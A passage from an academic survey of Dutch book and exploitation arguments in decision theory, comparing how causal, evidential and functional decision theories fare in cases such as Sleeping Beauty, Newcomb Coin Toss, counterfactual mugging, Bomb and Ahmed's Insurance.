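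Mary's losses aren't voluntary, because she has to bet on every game. If she could decline, she would sit out whenever she heard that she would lose. She would bet on the Red Sox in the other 10% of games and gain an average of $0.20 per game.

### A Dutch book against Sleeping Beauty

Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) constructs a stronger case that doesn't need a predictor. It uses a variation on the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the original problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. "Halfers" think her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3.

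An earlier Dutch book by Christopher Hitchcock targets halfers. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. A halfer who follows CDT considers all these bets fair, but if she buys them, she loses 5 however the coin lands. A halfer who follows EDT refuses the bets offered when she wakes, because if the coin landed tails, she would buy on both days and lose 20, whereas on heads she would gain only 10. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the halfer position, argues that CDT is the wrong decision theory for this problem.

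Rachael Briggs proved that halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT are safe from Dutch books of this kind. But her proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. In Conitzer's version, she wakes on both days and sees the colour of her room. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

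The bookmaker offers two bets:

- Bet 1, which he offers once on Sunday, costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey.
- Bet 2, which he offers whenever she wakes in a white or black room, costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room isn't grey.

Beauty loses 2 if she accepts every bet, whatever the coins do.

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
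| Bet 1 | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Bet 2 on Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Bet 2 on Tuesday | No bet | +9 | +9 | No bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Bet 1 is worth 1 on average, so everyone accepts it. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, she can rule out the last sequence in the table, and she gives each of the other three a credence of 1/3. Conitzer thinks halfers and thirders should agree on these credences. A follower of CDT values Bet 2 at 2/3 × 33 − 24 = −2 and refuses it.

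A follower of EDT also considers what she does in the black room. The two rooms are symmetrical, so accepting the bet in one is strong evidence that she accepts it in the other. With probability 2/3, she will see both rooms and gain 9 in each. With probability 1/3, the other room is grey and she loses 24. The bet has a V-value of 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts it. She does the same if she wakes in a black room.

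Conitzer explains that the agent considers a biased selection of black rooms. Waking in a white room rules out "black, then grey", the only sequence in which betting in a black room loses money. On Sunday, before she has seen any rooms, she would value a policy of accepting Bet 2 at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3.

Beauty is sure to lose money, even though she could have lost nothing by refusing every bet and the bookmaker knows nothing that she doesn't. It is hard to see why she would accept the bet in a white room and refuse it in a black one, so her choice in one seems to be evidence about her choice in the other, though a defender of EDT could deny this. A follower of CDT who forgets just as much refuses Bet 2, so memory loss alone doesn't explain why Beauty loses money.

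Demski argued that EDT is dynamically consistent if payoffs depend only on what the agent actually does. This condition holds here, so his argument must at least also assume that the agent doesn't forget in this way. An agent who chooses a whole policy on Sunday, as in the policy versions of EDT and FDT, refuses Bet 2 and makes 1 on average from Bet 1.

### Newcomb Coin Toss

When one-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich, two-boxers usually answer that the predictor gave them worse options. Wells looks for a problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of CDT and can't give this answer.

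Wells begins with Viewcomb, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look inside the opaque box for free or pay not to look. An agent who follows EDT will take both boxes if she looks, whatever she sees. With a 90% accurate predictor, she would then expect $101,000, compared with $900,000 if she takes one box without looking. She will therefore pay up to $799,000 to avoid free information. If the fee is below that amount, she still ends up richer on average than followers of CDT, so Viewcomb doesn't give CDT the advantage Wells wants.

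His main example, Newcomb Coin Toss, works as follows:

1. A distributor tosses a fair coin. She puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if it lands heads and a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails.
2. A predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free. The agent must do one or the other.
3. The predictor turns a light on if the box contains the cheque and he foresaw the agent taking it for free. He turns the light off if it contains the invoice and he foresaw a purchase. In the other two cases, he tosses a coin to decide.
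4. The agent can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to see it.
5. The agent buys the box or takes it for free.

Buying the box for $3,000 is evidence that it contains the cheque, even though paying seems absurd when the box is also available for free. Suppose the predictor is infallible, the light is on, and the agent buys the box. The predictor must have foreseen the purchase, and he would have turned the light off if the box had contained the invoice, so it must contain the cheque. If the agent takes the box for free instead, the probability that it contains the cheque is only 2/3. The V-values, to the nearest dollar, are as follows.

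| | Light on | Light off | Light not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | +$3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Take it for free | +$2,667 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |

A follower of EDT who looks at the light will buy the box whatever she sees. She knows this in advance, so she expects to lose $2,000 on average if she looks. If she pays the $2,000 fee not to see the light, she will take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average, so she pays the fee.

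A follower of CDT always takes the box for free, because buying it leaves him $3,000 worse off whatever it contains. He has no reason to pay the fee, and he gains $1,000 on average.

The distributor tosses her coin before the predictor acts, so both kinds of agent get the cheque equally often. The prediction affects only the light. Wells concludes that followers of EDT do worse because they make worse decisions, so he gives up EDT.

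The case resembles Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, but in that problem nothing relevant happens between the two choices. Here the agent would see the light between them, so a defender of EDT can say that new information changes the value of buying the box. But the value would change in the same direction whatever the light showed, and the agent knows this before she decides whether to look.

The agent can't avoid the risk of the invoice, because she has to take the box. If she could refuse to take part, a follower of EDT would do so and lose nothing. The fee is still a voluntary loss, since she could have kept her $2,000 and taken the free box.

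At these prices, the predictor has to be right about 97% of the time, but a less accurate predictor is enough if the price is lower. If he is right 75% of the time, the box could cost $1,300 and the fee could be $1,200. A follower of EDT would still buy the box after seeing the light, so she would pay the fee and lose $200 on average.

If an agent who follows EDT could commit herself by giving written instructions to a proxy, she would keep the fee and take the box for free. Some philosophers hold that a theory's strange results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't commit themselves in advance. Wells replies that followers of CDT can't commit themselves either, yet they do well, so this inability can't explain why followers of EDT end up poorer.

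Ahmed objects that the two agents aren't in the same situation when they decide about the fee, because one knows she will later follow EDT and the other knows he will follow CDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, answers that the agents' beliefs differ in Newcomb's problem too, since a two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and a one-boxer expects it to be full. If such differences made the comparison unfair, one-boxers couldn't use their wealth as an argument.

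Ahmed's objection shows that paying the fee isn't itself the mistake. Weatherson notes that a follower of CDT who expected to switch to EDT before the second choice would pay it too. But the criticism still applies to the decision to buy a box that is available for free. A follower of EDT can defend that decision much as Ahmed and Price defend betting on the Red Sox, by pointing out that among people who see the light on, those who buy the box make $3,000 and those who take it for free average $2,667.

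### Weatherson's signalling game

Weatherson offers a case that Ahmed's objection doesn't affect. A fair coin lands where only Chooser can see it. Chooser says "Up" or "Down", and Demon hears this and then guesses how the coin landed. Demon wants to guess correctly and has already predicted, almost perfectly, what Chooser would say after heads and what she would say after tails. Chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows.

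| Coin | Chooser says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, Up is obviously better, so every theory recommends it and Demon expects it. After tails, the value of each option depends on what Demon predicted.

| After tails | Demon foresaw Up | Demon foresaw Down |
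|---|---|---|
| Say Up | 34 | 40 |
| Say Down | 22 | 44 |

If Demon predicted Up after both results, hearing Up tells him nothing about the coin, so he guesses at random and Chooser gets 34 on average. Hearing Down would surprise him, so he would guess at random then too, and Chooser would get 22 on average. If he predicted Down after tails, he takes Up to mean heads and Down to mean tails, which gives the payoffs of 40 and 44.

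A follower of EDT expects Demon to have predicted her correctly, so she compares 34 with 44 and says Down. Demon can therefore always tell how the coin landed. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42.

Gallow's version of CDT recommends Up after tails, because the two payoffs for Up total 74 and the two for Down total 66. Someone who follows it always says Up, and Demon has to guess. She averages 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall.

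Some versions of CDT don't give this result. Weatherson notes that the versions defended by Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson recommend Down after tails, as EDT does. Spencer and Melissa Fusco allow either option, and Joyce's recommendation depends on what Chooser expects to do when she starts deliberating.

Followers of EDT and of Gallow's theory choose differently despite having the same relevant beliefs. Both have seen tails, and both know that they would have said Up after heads. But their opportunities are less equal than in Newcomb Coin Toss. After heads, a follower of EDT has no real chance of getting 400, because Demon has foreseen that she would say Down after tails. A defender of EDT could complain about this as two-boxers complain about Newcomb's predictor.

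The follower of EDT gains less but doesn't lose anything, because none of the payoffs is negative. If somebody charged admission, she would refuse to pay more than the 42 units she expects to receive. Before the toss, she would pay up to 85 units to commit herself to always saying Up, but even at that price she would expect to do no worse than without the commitment.

Weatherson doesn't consider this an argument against EDT. If we replace the 400 with a number below 60, followers of EDT do better on average than followers of Gallow's theory. But the two theories differ only after tails, when Chooser can no longer win that prize. The size of the prize therefore affects which theory makes people richer, even though it is irrelevant under both theories to the choice on which they differ. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't consistently use riches as an argument against CDT.

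The policy version of FDT does take the prize into account. Always saying Up is worth 127, while saying Up after heads and Down after tails is worth 42. A follower of FDT therefore says Up after tails and gets an average of 34, when a follower of EDT would get 44. She accepts this loss because her policy would have earned her much more if the coin had landed heads.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, an agent gives up money for the same reason and gets nothing in return. An honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent knows these rules, the coin has landed tails, and the predictor will never repeat the offer.

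Followers of CDT and standard EDT refuse to pay. The agent has already missed the $10,000, so paying neither causes a benefit nor is evidence of one. The policy version of FDT evaluates the agent's policy from the point of view before the toss. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Followers of FDT therefore pay, as do followers of the version of EDT that avoids XOR Blackmail by choosing policies without updating.

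The agent could keep the $100 by refusing, so the loss is voluntary when it pays. In some ways this is worse than buying a box in the Adversarial Offer, because the buyer has some chance of finding $3 and this agent has no chance of getting anything.

Proponents of FDT can still deny that this is exploitation, because the predictor loses an average of $4,950 to every agent who would pay. Before the toss, a follower of CDT would also sign a binding contract to pay after tails, since the contract would cause the predictor to offer him the prize.

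Somebody could make money by lying, for instance by falsely claiming to have tossed a coin. The victim would then lose because she was misinformed, which doesn't show that her decision theory is at fault. But followers of FDT are more vulnerable to this kind of lie, since followers of CDT and EDT would refuse to pay even if they believed it.

### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing to pay protects followers of FDT from a blackmailer who wants their money. She has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it became public. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program once it has started. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

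Once the program is running, followers of CDT and EDT pay $1,000 to save $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, so she targets them. They then lose money whether or not they pay, though both would have paid in advance to commit to refusing. Followers of FDT refuse to pay, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly would not target them.

Suppose the blackmailer mistakenly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for a policy of paying. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a follower of FDT should refuse even after receiving the blackmail letter. She then loses $1,000,000, although she knows that paying $1,000 would have prevented the loss. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she should pay according to FDT.

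*On Functional Decision Theory* objects that the agent chooses after the blackmail has begun. She can't choose not to be blackmailed, so it is irrelevant to her that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks that refusing would be insane when a single payment of $1 would save her from ruin. He admits that he can't prove this from premises that defenders of FDT would accept.

Critics compare what an agent can still get once it knows its situation, and by that measure a follower of FDT who receives the blackmail letter does much worse than a follower of CDT. Proponents also count the cases in which followers of FDT never receive a letter. Schwarz accepts that an engineer building an agent might reasonably care about those cases too, but he suggests that the engineer could get a similar result by building a CDT agent too proud to submit to blackmail.

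He also describes a case called Procreation, in which FDT seems to do badly by its own standard. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so under FDT he should have children. Followers of FDT have much worse lives in this situation than followers of CDT, who can decline to have children without putting their own existence at risk.

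### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives the most extreme example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and the agent can see the bomb. Nobody else is left in the universe, and the agent will never face another predictor.

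CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if the agent's decision procedure output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have chosen Left too and the box would be empty. Always taking Right costs $100 each time, while always taking Left leads to death once in a trillion trillion times, so taking Left is the better policy unless dying is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

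MacAskill argues that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of its situation and of each option's payoff should choose the option with the highest payoff. Such an agent has no probabilities to weigh, so he thinks every plausible decision theory should satisfy the principle.

Demski replies that a decision theory should maximise expected utility according to the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent observes anything. By that standard, taking Left is an excellent bet that has turned out badly. He compares the critic to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational.

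The comparison leaves out an important difference. The gambler can't take back his bet, but the agent can still pay $100 and live. Defenders of FDT will answer that the predictor would foresee this change of mind. An agent who would switch to Right on seeing the bomb will almost certainly find one and pay $100.

Nobody could use Bomb to take money from followers of FDT. They keep their $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and nobody profits when one dies. The agent can't avoid a loss entirely, since the only alternative to the bomb costs $100. MacAskill objects that an agent following FDT takes the bomb instead of limiting its loss to that amount.

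In the discussion of MacAskill's essay that Demski joined, another commenter asked what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. In that case, FDT can recommend taking Left if Left looks empty and Right if Left contains a bomb, and the objection no longer applies.

If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated. As in Neal's simulation defence of CDT, what it should do then depends on whether it would care about the real agent's money even if it were the simulation. If it would, taking Left makes sense, because a simulation that chooses Left saves the real agent $100. If it cares only about itself, it would prefer Right. Another commenter pointed out that even a selfish agent would want to commit to Left before opening its eyes. But the two commenters agreed that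 a selfish agent that saw the bomb without having committed would be rational to take Right.

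## What an expected loss or a sure loss shows about rationality

Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all lose money in some problem, so a loss can't by itself show that an agent is irrational. People also lose money on good bets, such as paying $1 for a 50% chance of $3. To infer irrationality from a loss, a critic needs another premise, for instance that the agent could see the loss coming and had a better option. The best known argument of this kind concerns two-boxers, who don't lose money but end up poorer than one-boxers.

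### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually end up far richer than people who take both, and everyone knows this in advance. One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational.

Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the argument as a conversation between two game-show contestants, the one-boxer Erica and the two-boxer Chloe. The predictor was 90% accurate. Erica won $1,000,000 and Chloe won $1,000. The result of one game might be due to luck, so Erica works out what each of them would win on average if they played many times. One-boxing would average $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The more games they play, the more likely their average winnings are to be close to these figures, so Chloe can't blame bad luck.

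Chloe blames her opportunities instead, as David Lewis and other causal theorists do. The predictor put a million dollars in front of Erica and an empty box in front of Chloe, and Chloe took all the money she could. She reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Erica and Chloe each found the large box empty, but a contestant called Fred saw $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other, and took only the million. Fred went home richer than Erica, but Erica agrees that he was wrong to leave the $1,000 behind. So even Erica doesn't always treat wealth as evidence of rationality.

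Erica answers that Fred's choice differed from hers because he could see a million dollars and she couldn't. She thinks it is fair to compare people's winnings if they have the same options, evidence, credences and desires, as she and Chloe did in the final game. Chloe thinks a fair comparison also requires the same amount of money in the boxes. To settle this, they would have to decide whether the contents of the opaque box are part of a contestant's circumstances or should be credited to her choice, which CDT and EDT theorists already disagree about. Lewis thought the argument ended in a standoff.

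### Judging a choice by the wealth it creates

Chloe doesn't want to say that rationality has nothing to do with money in a game played for money. She first suggests that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more from the same boxes. By this test, one-boxing is irrational, but the test is too strict in another game, where a contestant opens one of two doors. A predictor who is 80% accurate puts $100 behind the door she thinks the contestant won't open. Whichever door the contestant opens, he wins $20 on average and would have won $80 by opening the other. The test therefore makes both choices irrational, although one of them must surely be permissible.

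Chloe therefore measures how much each choice squanders, which is how much more the alternative would have earned on average, given what the boxes or doors usually contain when someone makes that choice. A choice is irrational if the alternative squanders less. Each door squanders $60, so either is permissible. One-boxing squanders $1,000, whereas two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing would have, so one-boxing is irrational. On this view, an agent's rationality depends on how much wealth its choice creates rather than how much it ends up with.

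Chloe's best argument for this measure is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor pays the million into the contestant's bank account the day before. The contestant then decides only whether to take the extra $1,000, so one-boxing adds nothing to her fortune and two-boxing adds $1,000. Chloe sees no relevant difference between this game and the original, so she thinks we should count the contestants' earnings the same way in both.

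Her measure gives a stranger result in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the contestant to take Y, and nothing if he expected her to take X. He is right 90% of the time. People who take X win $10 on average and would have won $20 with Y, so they squander $10. People who take Y win $20 and would have won $90 on average with X, so they squander $70. Chloe concludes that she must take X, although on average she will win half as much as Erica, who takes Y.

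If we subtract $20 from every payoff, taking Y becomes keeping your money, and taking X becomes paying $20 for an envelope that contains $10 on average. For someone who values every dollar equally, this is the same choice as before, so Chloe should buy the envelope. She should also prefer buying B1 to refusing in the Adversarial Offer, because buying it squanders $0.25 on average compared with refusing, while refusing squanders about $1.63 on average compared with buying it, if the seller's mistakes are evenly divided. Her measure explains how two-boxers could be rational despite being poorer, but by the same measure it is rational to pay $1 for a box that contains $0.75 on average.

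### When the agent could have declined

The complaint about opportunities is less convincing when the agent could have declined to take part, so Oesterheld and Conitzer look for voluntary losses. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer could have kept his dollar whatever the boxes contained, so his opportunities can't explain why he is poorer than someone who refused.

In both the Adversarial Offer and the envelope game, the agent turns down an option that pays a known amount whatever the predictor foresaw, and takes one that pays less on average. Refusing the Adversarial Offer pays exactly $0, and envelope Y pays exactly $20. This feature matters, and ending up below zero does not, because subtracting $20 in the envelope game turned an average win of $10 into an average loss of $10 without changing the choice. Newcomb's problem gives the two-boxer no better-paying sure option to turn down, since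 the only amount she can be sure of is the $1,000 in the transparent box, and she takes it.

Causal theorists can accept all this and still defend the purchase. People often give up a sure amount for a chance of more, which is reasonable if the expected gain is large enough. By the buyer's own calculation, the better box has a U-value of at least $0.50, so he has a reason to buy it rather than take a sure $0. To show that he is wrong, a critic has to explain why we should calculate his expectations differently.

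### Why a sure loss is harder to arrange

Saying that the buyer "expects to lose" $0.25 may beg the question, because the figure is a V-value and causal theorists deny that V-values should guide choice.

However, the two sides agree about what will happen. A causal theorist betting on someone else's purchases will also predict that the buyer loses about $25 per hundred boxes. In the Opt-Out case, where the buyer can pay $0.20 on Monday to cancel Tuesday's offer, he makes the same prediction about his own purchase. But he denies that this prediction should count when he decides whether to buy. The critic therefore needs a further premise, that an agent shouldn't make a purchase it expects to lose money on if it could decline and lose nothing. Many people find this premise obvious, but a causal theorist will say that it is just EDT's rule applied to a choice with a safe option.

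A sure loss avoids this dispute because nobody has to weigh the outcomes. But a seller can't obtain one from a follower of CDT with a single offer that loses money under every hypothesis about her prediction. Refusing would be better under every hypothesis, so causal dominance forbids the purchase, and anyone who maximises U obeys causal dominance.

If the seller predicts perfectly, the buyer in the Adversarial Offer always loses his dollar. The loss is certain only because his buying a box is conclusive evidence that she predicted it. Before he buys, at least one box has a positive U-value. He is sure that he will lose if he buys, just as a two-boxer facing a perfect predictor is sure that she will win only $1,000. A causal theorist who isn't troubled by the two-boxer's certainty can be equally untroubled by the buyer's.

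If the predictor is fallible, the seller needs the buyer to make more than one choice to guarantee a loss. In the Opt-Out case, the buyer who pays the fee ends up $0.20 worse off than if he had refused both offers, whatever the seller predicted. The critic no longer has to choose between U-values and V-values, but does need a reason to judge the buyer's choices together.

### Ahmed's principle about sequences

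Ahmed draws this reason from the argument for two-boxing. As Schwarz explains in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, that argument relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would make you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a second one, that you shouldn't make a series of choices if you know beforehand that some identifiable alternative series would make you better off. CDT violates the second principle in Newcomb Insurance, where an agent takes one or two boxes and then bets on whether the predictor was right. Ahmed concludes that causal theorists have no good reason to accept the principle for single acts.

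A better alternative is "identifiable" only if the agent knows which one it is. In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who faces a fallible seller knows only that the other box is probably full. If the seller predicts perfectly, the buyer can identify a better alternative to every option. If he buys one box, he knows that the other is full, and if he refuses, he knows that both are full. The principle for single acts then forbids all three options, so causal theorists may have reason to limit the principle whatever they think about sequences.

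Schwarz accepts the principle for single acts but rejects Ahmed's extension. He thinks the point of the principle is that an agent should make the most of its present situation. He also thinks an agent should treat its future choices much like another person's. If two people both defect in a prisoner's dilemma, each knows that both would have been better off cooperating. But neither could have made both cooperate, so neither has to regard defecting as a mistake.

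He admits that it would still be natural to expect an agent's choices to fit together if it keeps the same desires, learns from evidence in the usual way and knows it will choose rationally. For such an agent, one might expect a plan to be rational to choose in advance if and only if each step is rational when the time comes. CDT doesn't guarantee this either. In the version of Newcomb Insurance with an unpredictable coin, the best plan is to toss the coin and then bet "wrong", but Schwarz's preferred version of CDT doesn't recommend tossing it if the agent makes the choices separately.

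In a follow-up, Schwarz distinguishes this requirement from a weaker one, that an agent who has completed the first part of a rational plan may rationally complete the rest. The coin example doesn't violate the weaker requirement. If the agent tosses the coin, the predictor can only have guessed the result, and the agent should then bet, as planned, that the guess was wrong.

### A game between two selves

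Spencer rejects CDT, but he agrees with Schwarz that a rational agent can make a series of choices that leaves it worse off. He calls an agent *diachronically exploited* if it makes a sequence of choices that it knows will pay a fixed amount when another available sequence would certainly have paid more. His example of harmless exploitation is Ahmed's Insurance, a variation on Newcomb Insurance.

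An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that contains $10. The opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor predicted that she would take it alone, and a bill for $50 if he predicted that she would take both. Before looking inside the opaque box, she must also bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 if it was and loses $75 if it wasn't. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 if it was and loses $25 if it wasn't.

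| | Opaque box contains $50 | Opaque box contains a $50 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, bet "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

The agent can guarantee herself $25 by taking only the opaque box and betting "wrong". But the predictor is much more than 75% reliable, so she knows she will bet "right", and taking both boxes therefore has a U-value of −$15. If she thinks the $50 and the bill are equally likely, taking only the opaque box has a U-value of 0.5 × $75 − 0.5 × $125 = −$25. So she takes both boxes, bets "right" and is certain to lose $15.

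Spencer treats the agent before and after she takes the boxes as two players in a game. Both want her to end up with as much money as possible, and both evaluate a pair of choices by its U-value. The earlier player thinks the $50 and the bill are equally likely. The later player knows how many boxes she took and is 90% confident that the predictor foresaw it. Each cell below gives the earlier player's valuation, then the later player's.

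| | Later player bets "right" | Later player bets "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier player takes the opaque box | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Earlier player takes both boxes | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

The earlier player does $10 better by taking both boxes, whichever bet the later player makes, and the later player does better by betting "right", whichever boxes the earlier player took. They end up with −$15 each when they could have had $25 each, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Spencer thinks both choices are rational and concludes that a perfectly rational agent can be exploited in this way.

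A causal theorist might not need this defence. If the agent's credence that the opaque box contains the bill falls below 45%, taking only that box has the higher U-value. Once she has decided to take it alone, she is 90% confident that it contains $50 and expects to win $55 in total. Taking only the opaque box and taking both boxes are each stable choices, and under Schwarz's rule of choosing the best equilibrium, she would take only the opaque box.

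As Spencer points out, the two-player defence fails in Two Rooms, because both selves rank every plan for entering Room 2 above taking the $35. It also fails in the Opt-Out case. Suppose the buyer is evenly divided between the boxes and the seller's mistakes are evenly divided. On both Monday and Tuesday, he assigns a value of about $0.69 to the plan of buying either box, $0 to refusing both offers and −$0.20 to paying the fee. His two selves agree that paying the fee is the worst plan, so a conflict between them can't explain why he pays it.

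In Ahmed's Insurance, the two players have different beliefs because the later one has learned something about the prediction from the earlier one's choice. In the Opt-Out case, the buyer has the same beliefs on both days but values the purchase differently when he is predicting it than when he is deciding on it.

### Is the loss a tragedy of the commons?

Gallow offers a similar defence for the switching case, where an agent who follows CDT takes one of three boxes and then pays $60 to exchange it. In a tragedy of the commons, each fisherman may gain by catching more fish, even though everyone suffers when they all do. Gallow thinks the same can happen between the stages of a person's life if she can't bind her later self to a course of action.

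He also shows that the agent would pay to change the order in which she considers the boxes. In pairwise choices, CDT ranks B above A, C above B and A above C. If she pays $60, she may take B or go on to choose between A and C. She would choose A from that pair, and she prefers B to A, so she takes B. If she doesn't pay, she may take A or go on to choose between B and C. She would choose C from that pair, and she prefers A to C, so she takes A. Her first choice is therefore between B minus $60 and A, and she prefers B minus $60, so she pays. She could have had B without paying by passing over A and then choosing B over C, which would have left her $60 richer whatever the boxes contain.

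Schwarz agrees that we can't always judge from the results of a sequence whether each choice in it was rational, but he rejects the comparison with a commons. Fishermen ruin a commons because each cares more about his own catch than about the total. Schwarz argues that this couldn't happen if they were all utilitarians who cared only about the total. The agent in the switching case wants the largest total payoff at both steps, so her two selves are like those utilitarians.

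Players who want the same thing can still get stuck with a bad result, though. Once the agent in Ahmed's Insurance has settled on taking both boxes, she is 90% confident that the opaque box contains the bill, both when she takes the boxes and when she bets. Her two selves then have the same beliefs as well as the same aim, and they value the four sequences as follows.

| | Bet "right" | Bet "wrong" |
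|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | −$105 | $25 |
| Take both boxes | −$15 | −$45 |

Both selves would prefer the $25 in the top right to the −$15 they are heading for. But changing only the boxes would lead to −$105, and changing only the bet would lead to −$45, so neither self can improve the result alone. They want the same result but fail to coordinate, and Schwarz's point about control applies directly. This doesn't explain the switching case, where a follower of CDT who is about to take one box and swap it always thinks that starting with a different box would have been better.

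Gallow accepts that his defence requires anyone who likes diachronic Dutch books to be much more careful about which ones they accept. It also requires causal theorists to give up Wells's argument that followers of EDT are irrational because they end up poorer in Newcomb Coin Toss, since by a parallel argument followers of CDT would be irrational for paying to reorder the boxes. Gallow adds that either side could instead hold that rationality requires people to stick to good plans they have made. Followers of both theories would then escape objections of this kind, but if neither side accepts the requirement, both remain exposed.

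### What a Dutch book is supposed to show

On a reading that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, the loss in a Dutch book is a symptom of inconsistency. Someone who would pay 51 cents for each of two opposite $1 bets has conflicting valuations, even if nobody ever offers them the bets. A Dutch book can also be read as a practical warning that somebody could take the agent's money, but that warning is easy to dismiss because most people never meet a suitable bookmaker and can refuse to bet if they do.

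On this reading of the Opt-Out case, the buyer is inconsistent because he values a purchase differently on Monday and on Tuesday. A causal theorist can reply that the two valuations answer different questions, since on Monday the buyer is predicting a purchase and on Tuesday he is considering what it would cause. Ahmed thinks the trouble comes from treating one's own present choice as special in this way. He rejects the idea that agents have a perspective on their own acts that lets them ignore evidence any observer can see.

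Oesterheld and Conitzer accept some changes of view over time, but they find no event between Monday and Tuesday that would justify this one. They add that people who defend this kind of inconsistency often argue that it doesn't expose the agent to a Dutch book. That defense fails here because the buyer pays $0.20 and gets nothing in return.

A causal theorist could reject Dutch book arguments altogether. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are themselves Dutch books, and CDT is a version of expected utility theory. They think it would be odd to follow these arguments as far as expected utility "but no further". They acknowledge that this objection doesn't apply to someone who accepts expected utility for other reasons.

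Another possibility is to accept Dutch book arguments that use simultaneous bets and reject those that require several choices over time. The distinction isn't arbitrary, because an agent who makes all its bets at once controls all of them. But it means giving up a well-known diachronic Dutch book argument for conditionalisation, the rule that an agent who learns something should adopt its earlier credences conditional on what it learned. Causal theorists rely on this rule when they say that an agent's choice changes its beliefs about the prediction, so they would need another defence of it.

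Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that we should be careful about judging a decision theory by sequences of choices, and that philosophers need to do more work on what such cases show. But a causal theorist who sets all these sequences aside still has to respond to the original Adversarial Offer. It involves only one choice, so he can't defend the purchase by saying that the buyer had no control over his later choices.
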